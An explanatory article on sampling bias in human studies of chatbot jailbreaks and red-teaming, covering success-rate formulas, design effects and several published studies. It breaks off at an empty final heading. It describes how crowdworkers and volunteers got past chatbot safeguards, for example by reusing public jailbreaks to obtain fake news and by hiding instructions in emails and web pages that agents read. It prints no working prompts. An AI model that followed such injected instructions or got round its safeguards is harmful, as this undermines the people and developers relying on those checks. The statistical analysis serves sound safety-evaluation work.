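# Sampling bias in user studies of chatbot harms and jailbreak success

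## Why the rate depends on who takes part

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, including requests for working malware or encouragement to self-harm, and often add filters around the model. Researchers measure how well these safeguards work in two ways. Some studies estimate how many users come to harm in ordinary use, and others recruit people to attack a chatbot and count how often they succeed.

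Both sorts of figures come from samples, in which dozens or thousands of people stand in for a much larger group. Sampling bias is the error caused by systematic differences between the people in a sample and the people the figure is meant to describe. Adding participants reduces chance error but not sampling bias, so a very large study can still have a great deal of it.

Chatbot studies recruit such different people that their results could depend on who takes part. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI systems, 38 of which used human attackers and 190 automated ones. Participants ranged from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed pay, prize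 money and appeals to help make AI safer. Feffer and colleagues then used the same language model as the attacker throughout and changed only its instructions. Over 22,500 simulated attacks, instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined harm explicitly were associated with lower ones. If wording alone can change the success rate, replacing a crowdworker with a professional probably can too.

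### The vocabulary

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a chatbot to produce content its safeguards should withhold. In a user study reported in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), people tried to get GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to write a believable fake news story. The model refused the plain request, so anyone who got the story had jailbroken it.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its makers can measure or fix the failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and used the conversations to train safer models. Red-teaming and jailbreaking overlap but are not the same. One of the models in that study had no safety training to bypass, so a worker who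 got it to misbehave was red-teaming but not jailbreaking.

The target population is the group a study is meant to draw conclusions about, such as every adult who used a certain chatbot last month. The sampling frame is the list, platform or channel from which participants are recruited. Ganguli and colleagues recruited mostly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose workers are a different group from American chatbot users. The US National Center for Education Statistics, in its *Statistical Standards*, uses "coverage error" for the difference between a figure for the people in the frame and the same figure for the target population. Yu and colleagues used social media and word of mouth to look for people who had already used a chatbot, and none of their participants were over 45.

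Self-selection occurs when people decide for themselves whether to take part, for reasons connected with the outcome. An open call to break a chatbot attracts people who suspect they can, and a survey about chatbot harms attracts people with something to report. Bailey and Brick (2024) explain in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* that when keenness to respond is related to what a survey measures, the error grows with the size of the population the volunteers come from. The twenty people keenest to answer a survey are far more unusual when they come from all the users of a popular chatbot than when they come from one village.

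Nonresponse occurs when people whom a study has selected or invited don't take part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of a programme in which outsiders attacked its filters, reports that the company invited 405 people and that some of them never became active. Perhaps they thought the filters were too hard to beat, or perhaps they had better-paid work; the two explanations would bias the result in opposite directions. NCES estimates the bias roughly by multiplying the nonresponse rate by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Suppose a company asks a random set of users whether its chatbot has ever harmed them, a fifth reply, and 10% of those say yes. If only 2% of the nonrespondents would have said yes, which nobody would know in practice, the true figure is 3.6% and the survey is too high by 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 percentage points.

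In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A chatbot company could draw one by giving each account that was active last month the same chance of an invitation. Outsiders have no list of accounts, so they would have to sample from a broader list, such as all household addresses (an example from the polling firm Gallup), and ask the respondents about chatbots. What the list contains also matters. A company that draws conversations at random, instead of accounts, gets a probability sample of conversations, in which someone who starts fifty a month appears fifty times as often as someone who starts one.

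An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, for example from an online panel or an open call. Panel firms recruit people online and offer them money or rewards for answering surveys, and some members give whatever answers keep the rewards coming. Bailey and Brick cite a study by Kennedy, Mercer and Lau in which more than 5% of opt-in respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If a harm affects one chatbot user in a hundred, false yeses at that rate would outnumber the true ones five to one.

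Prominent political polls that contact people at random now get answers from as few as 1% or 2% of them, and Bailey and Brick say plainly that random contact with so few responses does not give a random sample. Random contact still limits the bias, since a researcher hears from the people keenest to respond among a random few thousand rather than the keenest anywhere. Opt-in samples are useful for trying out a questionnaire or finding out what kinds of harm exist. They also seem to be better for comparing groups than for estimating rates. One study that Bailey and Brick cite found that they gave much the same effects in survey experiments as probability-based polls. A study that assigns volunteers at random to two chatbots might therefore rank them correctly but get both rates wrong.

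### Three questions, and a sample for each

A school considering a chatbot wants to know how often ordinary users encounter harm. The right participants are ordinary users doing what they normally do, most of whom presumably never attempt a jailbreak. Asking them to look for harm would distort the measurement, because the school also needs to know how many users look for it on their own.

A separate question is how often a typical person who tries to jailbreak the model succeeds. The target population is then the people who would try, and no list of them exists. The success rate also means little without a stated limit on attempts or time. Asking a cross-section of users to try a jailbreak comes close to measuring this rate, but it measures how often people succeed when told to try, and many of them would never have tried on their own.

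A study may instead need to find out whether any capable attacker can get through, which matters most where a single success could do great harm. For this it needs the best people it can find, good pay and a lot of time, and a representative sample doesn't help. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes recruits who fit fairly well, since most had jailbreaking experience and a fair number hunted bugs full-time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", as opposed to a measurement. A single success answers the question, but failures are much weaker evidence. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be 1% per attempt, because at that rate 300 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty. This bound also applies only to attackers like the ones who tried.

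Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is always an estimate of some underlying quantity, which has to be defined before anyone can compare two rates. The definition covers what counts as success, which harmful goals are included, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. They compare the problem to a clinical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. No medical journal would accept that, but the researchers find close equivalents in well-cited jailbreak papers. Who the attackers are surely belongs among the conditions too. If professional bug hunters succeed 60% of the time, that is worrying evidence about capable attackers, but we would still know almost nothing about how often students in a classroom would succeed.

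### Four traits that pass for expertise

Expertise covers at least four traits, and each affects the rate in a different way. Studies often treat it as a single scale by sorting participants into beginners and experts. Even the careful review by Feffer and colleagues has one dimension for participant expertise, with lay people near one end and both "licensed professionals" and "security practitioners" at the other, although a licensed pharmacist and a security tester have very little in common as attackers of a chatbot.

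The most basic factor is prior experience with chatbots. Someone who uses one every day has a sense of what it refuses and wastes fewer attempts on requests that won't work. All 92 participants in the study by Yu and colleagues had used ChatGPT, so even the jailbreaking novices had some experience with chatbots.

Practice at jailbreaking should raise the chance that a given attempt succeeds. In most studies, this is the trait researchers have in mind, and they usually rely on participants to report it themselves. Yu and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10 and labelled those who answered 6 or higher "Expert".

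Knowledge of the harmful subject matters less for getting an answer than for judging whether the answer is any good. Some crowdworkers in the Anthropic study asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. The workers scored their own success, and Ganguli and colleagues admit they did not know whether those workers could judge the replies. A confident but useless recipe would have looked like a success to a worker who could not.

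Motivation mainly affects how many attempts a person makes. Someone competing for prize money may keep trying for days, while a volunteer paid a flat fee may leave after ten minutes. Motivation is easy to mistake for experience because the same people tend to have both. The application form for *Constitutional Classifiers* asked people whether they were new, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, and "full-time" describes someone's income as much as their skill.

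### Counting successes

In a population made up of groups, group *g* has a share *w* of the people, each of its members makes *a* attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Three different numbers can be called "the success rate".

The pooled attempt success rate divides all successful attempts by all attempts, whoever made them:

Σ(w · a · p) ÷ Σ(w · a)

Each person counts in proportion to how often they tried. The average per person gives everyone the same weight:

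Σ(w · p)

The participant success rate is the share of people who succeed at least once within their budget. If attempts are independent, a person fails a times in a row with probability (1 − p)^a, which makes the rate

Σ w · [1 − (1 − p)^a]

Suppose 1,000 people try to jailbreak a chatbot. Of these, 900 are beginners who make 3 attempts each, with a 2% chance of success per attempt. The other 100 are motivated people who make 50 attempts each, with a 20% chance per attempt. The beginners succeed 54 times in 2,700 attempts, and the motivated people succeed 1,000 times in 5,000. The pooled rate is 1,054 successes in 7,700 attempts, or 13.7%. The motivated people are a tenth of the group but account for 95% of the successes.

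The average per person is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. A beginner who makes three attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.98³, about 5.9%, of succeeding at least once, and a motivated person who makes 50 is almost certain to. So about 53 beginners and all 100 motivated people succeed, which makes the participant success rate 15.3%.

Now suppose a study recruits 100 people from the same population by open call, of whom 80 are motivated and 20 are beginners. Everyone behaves exactly as before.

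| Measure | The 1,000 people | The study of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled attempt success rate | 13.7% | 19.7% |
| Average per person | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| Participant success rate | 15.3% | 81% |

The rates rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The pooled rate rises the least, by six percentage points, because motivated people already made most of the attempts in the full population. The share of people who succeed at least once rises from under a sixth to four-fifths. Reweighting can correct some of this bias if the study recorded which group each participant belonged to.

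The number of attempts matters as much as the mix of participants. If each beginner made 50 attempts, with the same 2% chance of success on each, 64% of them would succeed at least once, and the participant success rate for the whole population would be 67%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which the number of attempts was unequal. It reported a success rate of 89% for the researchers' own automated attack on Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and 31% for a rival attack. The 89% counted a harmful request as a success if at least one of 392 replies complied, while the 31% was based on a single reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of complying, 392 replies would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

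Red-teaming reports also sometimes differ in whose attempts they count. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to the earlier Anthropic work, counts red-teaming queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters. This is meant to exclude people who might have been using the programme for something other than red-teaming, which is sensible, but in principle it would also exclude anyone skilled enough that the filters rarely refused their queries.

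All the at-least-once figures above assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because people repeat ideas that have already failed. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 21 of the 46 novices responded to a refusal by resending the request with small changes, and none of those attempts worked. Pay can encourage this repetition. Some of the crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues paid by the task filled in one template over and over because that was the fastest way to finish.

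The formula can fail completely when people repeat the same idea. Suppose that 2% of beginners have an idea that always works, the other 98% have one that never does, and everyone keeps repeating their idea. The attempt success rate is still 2%, but the participant success rate is also 2%, whether people make 3 attempts or 50, while the formula predicts 5.9% and 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this with requests in place of people. They put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under many different settings, and the average chance that a single reply complied was about 20% under nearly all of them. The chance that at least one of 49 replies complied varied a good deal, and was higher in settings that gave more of the requests a small chance of compliance instead of practically none.

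People also learn between attempts, which has the opposite effect. If a beginner's chance of success rises from 2% on the first attempt to 4% on the second and 6% on the third, then 11.6% of beginners succeed within three attempts, about twice what the formula gives if the chance stays at 2%.

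## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study: a few people made most of the attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's early chatbots to misbehave. The models are long obsolete, and their success rates are only of historical interest. But Ganguli and colleagues described their workers, pay and methods in unusual detail and released the conversations, so the study still shows how a few very active people can dominate a pooled success rate.

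The study recruited 307 workers from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a task of five conversations, and could then take another task. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Workers saw a few example topics but otherwise decided for themselves what counted as bad behaviour. The researchers asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write down their plan first. Each conversation counted as one attack. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to get a bad reply instead of the one an ordinary user would have.

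The researchers assigned workers at random to one of twelve models, which came in three sizes and four versions. The plain version had almost no safety measures. The prompted version began with example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection sampling version generated sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the last version to get good ratings from the same kind of scorer.

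### Fifty workers and four-fifths of the attacks

About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, an average of about 623 each. The other 274 averaged 28. At Mechanical Turk rates, the average worker would have earned roughly $1,000 in the first group and about $50 in the second.

The workers also differed in ability. Ganguli and colleagues estimated this with a linear mixed model, a kind of regression suited to repeated measurements of the same people. Roughly, it splits each result into parts:

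result = effect of the chatbot + effect of the worker + adjustments + noise

The study measured the result of each attack by either the worker's own rating or the automatic scorer's mark for the worst reply in the conversation. It estimated one number per worker, showing how far above or below average their results tend to be whichever chatbot they face, after adjusting for the platform and how harmful their written plan was. Someone with three attacks may just have been lucky, so the method pulls that person's estimate strongly towards the average and leaves the estimate for someone with 600 attacks mostly unchanged. Some workers were much better than average at getting harmful replies, and others were much worse.

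This could have biased the comparison between chatbots. If the best attackers faced the plain version more often, it would have looked weaker than it was. In Appendix A.3, the researchers compared the chatbots again with worker effects included, and they say the main results held. The version using rejection sampling was the hardest to attack, and the prompted version was about as easy as the plain one. The version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as model size increased, according to the automatic score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The appendix gives no coefficients, so readers can't tell how much the gaps between chatbots changed.

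A sample like this can rank chatbots correctly and still give a poor estimate of how often people in general would succeed. Suppose the busy workers succeed in 45% of attacks on chatbot A and 35% on chatbot B, while everyone else succeeds in 15% and 5%. If the busy workers make 80% of the attacks, the pooled rates are 39% and 29%. If every worker counts equally, the rates are about 20% and 10%. Chatbot B is safer by ten points either way, but counting workers equally lowers A's rate by about half and B's by about two-thirds.

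The example assumes that the gap between A and B is the same for everyone, as does a mixed model with a single number per worker. If the busy workers had a favourite trick that only chatbot B blocked, a different crowd might rank the two the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which people hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. It reports that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, yet the order of the 13 models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model, Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest to attack in the competition, but a Qwen model and an Amazon Nova model did worse in the rerun, so even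 a ranking depends somewhat on the mix of attacks.

### How many independent attacks were there?

Six hundred attacks by one person contain less information than one attack each by 600 people, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the measure to Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

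Suppose worker *i* makes *aᵢ* attacks and there are *n* attacks in all. Score each attack 1 for success and 0 for failure, with variance σ². Attacks by different workers are independent, but any two attacks by the same worker have correlation *r*, called the intraclass correlation. To get the variance of the pooled success rate, add up the variances of all the attacks and the covariances of all the pairs, then divide by n². Each worker contributes aᵢ(aᵢ − 1) pairs (counting each pair in both orders), and each pair has covariance rσ². The variance is therefore

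[nσ² + rσ² · Σaᵢ(aᵢ − 1)] ÷ n²

The attacks add up to n, so Σaᵢ(aᵢ − 1) equals Σaᵢ² − n. Writing m' for Σaᵢ² ÷ n turns the variance into

(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (m' − 1)r]

The part before the brackets is the variance for n independent attacks, so the part in brackets is the design effect.

m' is the average number of attacks made by the author of a randomly chosen attack. In the Anthropic study, 80% of attacks came from people who made about 623 each and 20% from people who made about 28 each, so m' is about 504, compared with 120 attacks for the average worker. This calculation assumes that everyone within each group made the same number of attacks, which gives the smallest possible m' for these totals. The true figure must be higher, since 50 pieceworkers are very unlikely to have made exactly the same number.

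The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between workers. Ganguli and colleagues don't report it, so any calculation has to assume a value. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a methods guide for studies that assign whole groups of students to treatments, puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. A value of 0.05 seems modest for this study. If the average success rate is 35%, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 means workers' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

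If r is 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so the 38,961 attacks give about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The table shows the results for other values of r, with the 95% margin of error around a success rate of 35%.

| Assumed r | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38,961 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.01 | 6 | 6,500 | ±1.2 points |
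| 0.05 | 26 | 1,500 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.10 | 51 | 760 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.20 | 102 | 380 | ±4.8 points |

If every worker had made twice as many attacks, the equivalent number at r = 0.05 would have risen only from about 1,490 to about 1,520. Doubling the number of workers, with the same spread of activity, would have doubled it.

A common shortcut replaces m' with the average number of attacks per worker. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* calls this a reasonable approximation when people contribute unequal amounts, but *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends it only when the amounts vary little. The second paper's advice is safer here, because the shortcut gives a design effect of 7 and makes the data equivalent to 5,600 independent attacks, almost four times too many. The released data include an anonymous ID number for each worker, so anyone can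 replace the assumptions with real values.

The design effect matters less for comparisons between chatbots, provided that the same people attack several of them. For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. The intraclass correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as about 407 independent ones. But because every prompt went to every model, differences between prompts cancelled out in comparisons between models, which made those comparisons more precise. A crowdworker who attacks several chatbots plays the same role as one of those prompts. The busiest workers in Anthropic's study probably attacked many of the twelve models, which would make their attacks more useful for ranking the models than for estimating the rate.

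These margins of error don't account for sampling bias, because the formula assumes that the 324 workers were drawn at random from the population of interest, which they weren't.

### Who the workers were

Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey. Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% of them had at least a college degree (their table adds to 64%), compared with 32.9% in the US census figure they cite. Nobody who answered was under 25, and only one person chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish".

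These percentages count every respondent equally, but the success rate gives more weight to workers who made more attacks. If most of the 50 busiest workers skipped the survey, it describes few of the people who made most of the attacks. Even if they all answered, their education and age could differ from those of the other 65 respondents. The researchers collected the survey anonymously and could not connect the answers to the attacks, so they could not test whether any group attacked differently or succeeded more often. For the same reason, nobody can now reweight the attacks to match the census.

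The census is a doubtful benchmark for the sample, since most Americans had never used a chatbot like the ones in the study. Data collection ended in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so probably few of the workers had much practice with one either.

### How pay affected which harms appeared

Some Mechanical Turk workers reused a template to get through more paid tasks, asking for insults and changing only the target and a letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues call these attacks low-quality but don't say how many there were.

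Templates suit some harms much better than others. A worker can ask for hundreds of insults by changing a word, but getting a chatbot to encourage self-harm may take a long, careful conversation that pays no more. When reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common labels, and self-harm and child abuse were among the less common. Pay was probably not the only reason, because the researchers also told workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which must have steered some people away from the worst subjects.

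Some harms didn't appear at all. The models were trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write harmful programs. Anthropic's staff, trying the models informally, found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the workers' data. The mix of themes also differs from ordinary use. *STAR* (2024), a study of how to instruct red-teamers, found that the most common themes in the Anthropic conversations were malicious use, explicit stories and help with crime. In real conversations that the researchers had flagged as undesirable, the most common were advice, computer code and refusals.

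Hourly pay would remove the reward for speed, but workers may then produce few attacks. Prize money rewards success, so it attracts people who expect to succeed.

### What counted as success

Workers rated their own attacks from 0, "not successful", to 4, "very successful", and on average reported success about 35% of the time. This figure pools attacks on all twelve models, but 46% of the attacks were on the largest prompted model, because Anthropic needed extra conversations with that model to train its automatic scorer. The 35% therefore depends on that decision as well as on who the workers were, and it isn't the success rate against any particular chatbot.

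Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on who judges it. The researchers took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, and had three other workers rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

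Even a kappa of 0.55 leaves a lot of disagreement. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two people guessing in that proportion would disagree about 45.5% of attacks. At a kappa of 0.55, two reviewers would still disagree about roughly one attack in five.

A few people made most of the attacks, so one prolific worker's leniency or strictness affects hundreds of the ratings in the pooled success rate. Leniency also raises the intraclass correlation, because a lenient worker reports success repeatedly, regardless of skill. The automatic score is only a partial check, because the scorer was trained to rate harm using the choices workers made during the attacks.

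### Attempts per person in later studies

Some later studies report how many attempts each person made, and the attempts can be even more concentrated among a few people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website of security puzzles built around language models. Users made 128 attempts on average, but the median was 18. One person made 37,698, or 18% of the total.

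That one person alone puts m' above 6,600. At r = 0.05, the whole collection would be only as informative as fewer than 650 independent attempts. This figure is rough, because a single correlation can't describe puzzles whose success rates ranged from 0.03% to 28%. The hardest puzzle received a quarter of all attempts, which helps explain why only 2% of attempts succeeded even though users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

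In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people after removing exact duplicates, and they plot how unevenly people contributed. They also looked for near-identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks, and found five families. In four of these, every attack came from a single person. Removing exact duplicates doesn't catch this kind of repetition, and the researchers say they left it in because they didn't know the right way to remove it.

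Other studies limit how much one person can contribute. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each had one 45-minute session, so nobody could dominate the data by working for weeks. They made 82 attempts in total, an average of 4.1 each. *IH-Challenge* (2026) gave each of its 127 American red-teamers ten assignments and let them choose how many attempts to make at each. Against GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, people made an average of about 33 attempts per assignment and succeeded on 36% of assignments, but on only 1.5% of attempts. Counting by assignment keeps a very persistent person from dominating the success rate, although persistence still raises the chance of success on each assignment.

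In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) would go further and count an expert's entire campaign as a single trial, because each attempt builds on the one before. That fits someone working at one target for a week, but it seems too strict for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who typically changed topic with every conversation. Kaur also proposes that developers publish the intraclass correlation and the equivalent number of independent trials with each result. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures for leading models, she found none that gave the information needed to calculate them.

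## Beginners and experienced users compared: a 92-person jailbreak study

Ganguli and colleagues could only estimate their workers' skill afterwards, from the results of the attacks. Yu and colleagues first asked participants how much they knew about jailbreaking, then gave equal numbers of novices and experts the same task. Their paper appeared at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in August 2024 and won a Distinguished Paper Award. In the abstract, they report that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". Their results support the weaker claim that novices could succeed but experts did better. The model they tested, GPT-3.5, is obsolete, so the results are historical, but direct comparisons of novices and experts are still rare.

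### Four groups of 23

The "novices" were 46 people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 1 to 5 out of 10, and the "experts" were 46 who chose 6 to 10. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their jailbreaks, and the other 23 had to work without AI.

The researchers chose an even split between novices and experts, which suits a comparison between the two. It also means that a success rate for all 92 people wouldn't describe any real population, since people who rate their jailbreaking knowledge at 6 or more are surely a small minority of chatbot users.

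Participants first heard an explanation of jailbreaking, without examples, so that they would come up with their own ideas. They then tried to get GPT-3.5 to write the fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked, starting a new conversation for each, and stop at any time. They were not told when they had succeeded. Each person received a $15 gift card at the end, regardless of how long they had stayed or how well they had done.

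Because pay was flat, interest was the main reason to keep going, so the expert groups may have differed from the novices in motivation as well as in practice. The study cannot separate the two.

### Best score and summed score

Yu and colleagues had people score the replies, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for little or no useful information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed answer. They recorded each participant's best score, because an attacker usually cares most about the most detailed answer. They also added up each participant's scores to identify more advanced attackers who had succeeded several times in different ways.

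The sum doesn't measure variety, though. Someone who finds one jailbreak that works and sends it ten times earns 30 points, while someone who gets a detailed story on the first attempt and leaves earns 3. A person who collects four nearly useless replies earns 4, and so beats the person who got the story. On average,

summed score = number of attempts × average score per attempt

so a person who makes four times as many attempts at the same level of skill gets four times the score.

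The best score also rises with the number of attempts, but it can't go above 3. Suppose everyone is equally skilled, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise meets a refusal. People who make 5 attempts have an average best score of 1.2 and an average sum of 1.5. For people who make 20 attempts, the averages are 2.6 and 6, so the extra attempts roughly double the best score and quadruple the sum.

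Yu and colleagues don't report the number of attempts in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the experts' higher sums came from skill. They later tested an automated system on 766 failed attempts from these sessions, which means participants failed at least eight times each on average. This average doesn't show whether the experts kept trying for longer.

The scale also doesn't settle what counts as success. A novice whose best score was 1 got past the refusal, but the reply contained almost nothing useful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated attacks on three openly available models and judged the same kinds of reply in different ways. One type of attack succeeded 96% of the time when judged by a keyword check, but 2.7% when a language model applied a stricter scoring guide. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts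 also reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. Switching from one measure to another could likewise reverse the ranking of novices and experts.

### Did expertise make a difference?

The experts were more likely than the novices to have a best score of 2 or 3, and their summed scores were generally higher. Some novices had a best score of 0, meaning GPT-3.5 refused all their attempts. Yu and colleagues show these results in charts but don't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

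The study supports "regardless of their expertise" only in the sense that people without much knowledge of jailbreaking could still succeed. This was worth knowing in 2024, when companies might have hoped that only hobbyists on specialist forums could get past their safeguards. But expertise did make a difference. In their discussion of limitations, the researchers write that the groups showed "clear differences in jailbreaking approaches and success rates".

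The user study's only significance test was a t-test comparing the 46 people who could use AI help with the 46 who couldn't. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116, against the researchers' threshold of 0.1). Each group contained 23 novices and 23 experts, so the test doesn't show whether expertise mattered. A t-test comparing novices with experts would have addressed the headline claim directly, and a test of both factors together could have shown whether AI help mattered more to novices.

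Even for AI help, the test is weak evidence of no effect. Yu and colleagues describe the p-value as the probability that there is no difference, which is a common mistake. It is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were really none. Their test statistic, −1.44, means that the average best scores of the two sides differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. With 46 people on each side, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, so AI help might have done nothing or might have mattered quite a lot. (An ordinary two-sided test would turn that statistic into a p-value of about 0.15 instead of 0.116, but the conclusion is the same.)

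### The first attempt, and all the later ones

The groups differed most clearly in how they started. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake news story, a request GPT-3.5 always refused. Of the 46 experts, 11 did the same. The gap is 61 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16, so the self-ratings did reflect a real difference between the groups. That difference may have been familiarity with what ChatGPT refuses more than skill at getting round a refusal.

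At most 7 novices (15%) and 35 experts (76%) tried anything other than the plain request on their first attempt, so no more than that could have succeeded on it. A study that allowed one attempt each could therefore have found a very large gap between the groups. This study's finding that novices often succeeded depends on its decision to allow unlimited attempts, which meant that a failed first attempt put them at very little disadvantage.

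It also depends on how hard the safeguards were to beat. Suppose an expert's chance of success on each attempt is always four times a novice's, everyone makes 20 attempts, and the attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt (novice, expert) | Novices who succeed at least once | Experts who succeed at least once | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40% | 88% | almost 100% | 12 points |
| 2%, 8% | 33% | 81% | 48 points |
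| 0.2%, 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 11 points |

Expertise makes a very large difference to jailbreak success against safeguards of moderate strength. It makes little difference when safeguards are so weak that nearly everyone succeeds or so strong that nearly everyone fails. A small gap between beginners and experienced users on GPT-3.5 would therefore be weak evidence about the gap on a model that is harder to jailbreak.

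### Novices tried more varied things

Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks already circulating online, often reusing the same keywords. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts did this and give the share as 95.3%, although 41 out of 46 is 89%. Novices found some of the same strategies on their own, and their attempts were more varied, which the researchers suggest is because novices had seen fewer examples to copy. One of the novices' approaches was new to the researchers, who had already collected 448 jailbreaks from the internet. Everyone who used that approach got at least one detailed answer.

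A company looking for unknown weaknesses therefore has good reason to recruit novices, even if they fail more often. Experts who have all read the same forum may produce fewer distinct attacks than the same number of people who have never seen it.

Because the experts rely on public jailbreaks, their advantage could also disappear quickly. If a company blocks the most popular ones, many experts will fail at the same time, while novices who never used them will do about as well as before. Knowledge still matters, though. On every model tested in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacks assembled by experts had a higher average success rate than random combinations of the same techniques.

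### Who counted as an expert

Yu and colleagues counted someone who answered 5 on the self-rating scale as a novice and someone who answered 6 as an expert, though the two may have known the same amount. The researchers say few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so the comparison is mostly between people who thought they knew little or a moderate amount and people who thought they knew somewhat more. Professional red-teamers might have done far better than either group.

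Mistakes in self-rating tend to make the groups look more alike. Suppose skilled people succeed 90% of the time and unskilled people 50%, and a fifth of each self-rated group belongs in the other. The "expert" group then succeeds 82% of the time and the "novice" group 58%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. Confidence could instead widen the gap. If confident people rate themselves highly and also keep trying for longer, their summed scores will exaggerate the value of knowledge.

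"Novice" also covered more than beginners (people who have used a chatbot but never tried to jailbreak it). Someone who rated their knowledge at 4 or 5 may well have tried it before. The study had no first-time chatbot users. The sample was young, with 59 of the 92 participants aged 18 to 25 and only 9 over 35. Yu and colleagues attribute this to requiring some experience with language models, which fewer of the older people they could reach had.

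The choice of task probably raised the success rates. Yu and colleagues also combined the jailbreaks they had collected online with 161 harmful requests of six kinds and sent them to three models. Requests for misinformation, which include fake news, had the highest success rates. Depending on the type of jailbreak, 31% to 40% of replies to these requests were not refusals, compared with 4% to 16% for sexually explicit content. GPT-4, which was already available, was harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5. The 92 participants therefore had one of the easier tasks and a model that was easier to jailbreak.

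Writing fake news also takes no specialist knowledge, so the study can't show what happens when an attacker has to understand the subject. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) measured subject knowledge and AI experience separately in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Their 41 participants had 24 hours to solve security puzzles with the help of an AI assistant. They weren't attacking the assistant, so the results don't measure jailbreak success. Among people with little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI, 64% got intermediate to high scores. Among those with little of either, 85% solved one puzzle or none. Only three people had security knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them also solved one or none.

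The separation wasn't perfect, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security puzzles people had already solved with AI. But a single scale from novice to expert would have misclassified some of these people.

### Novices and newer safeguards

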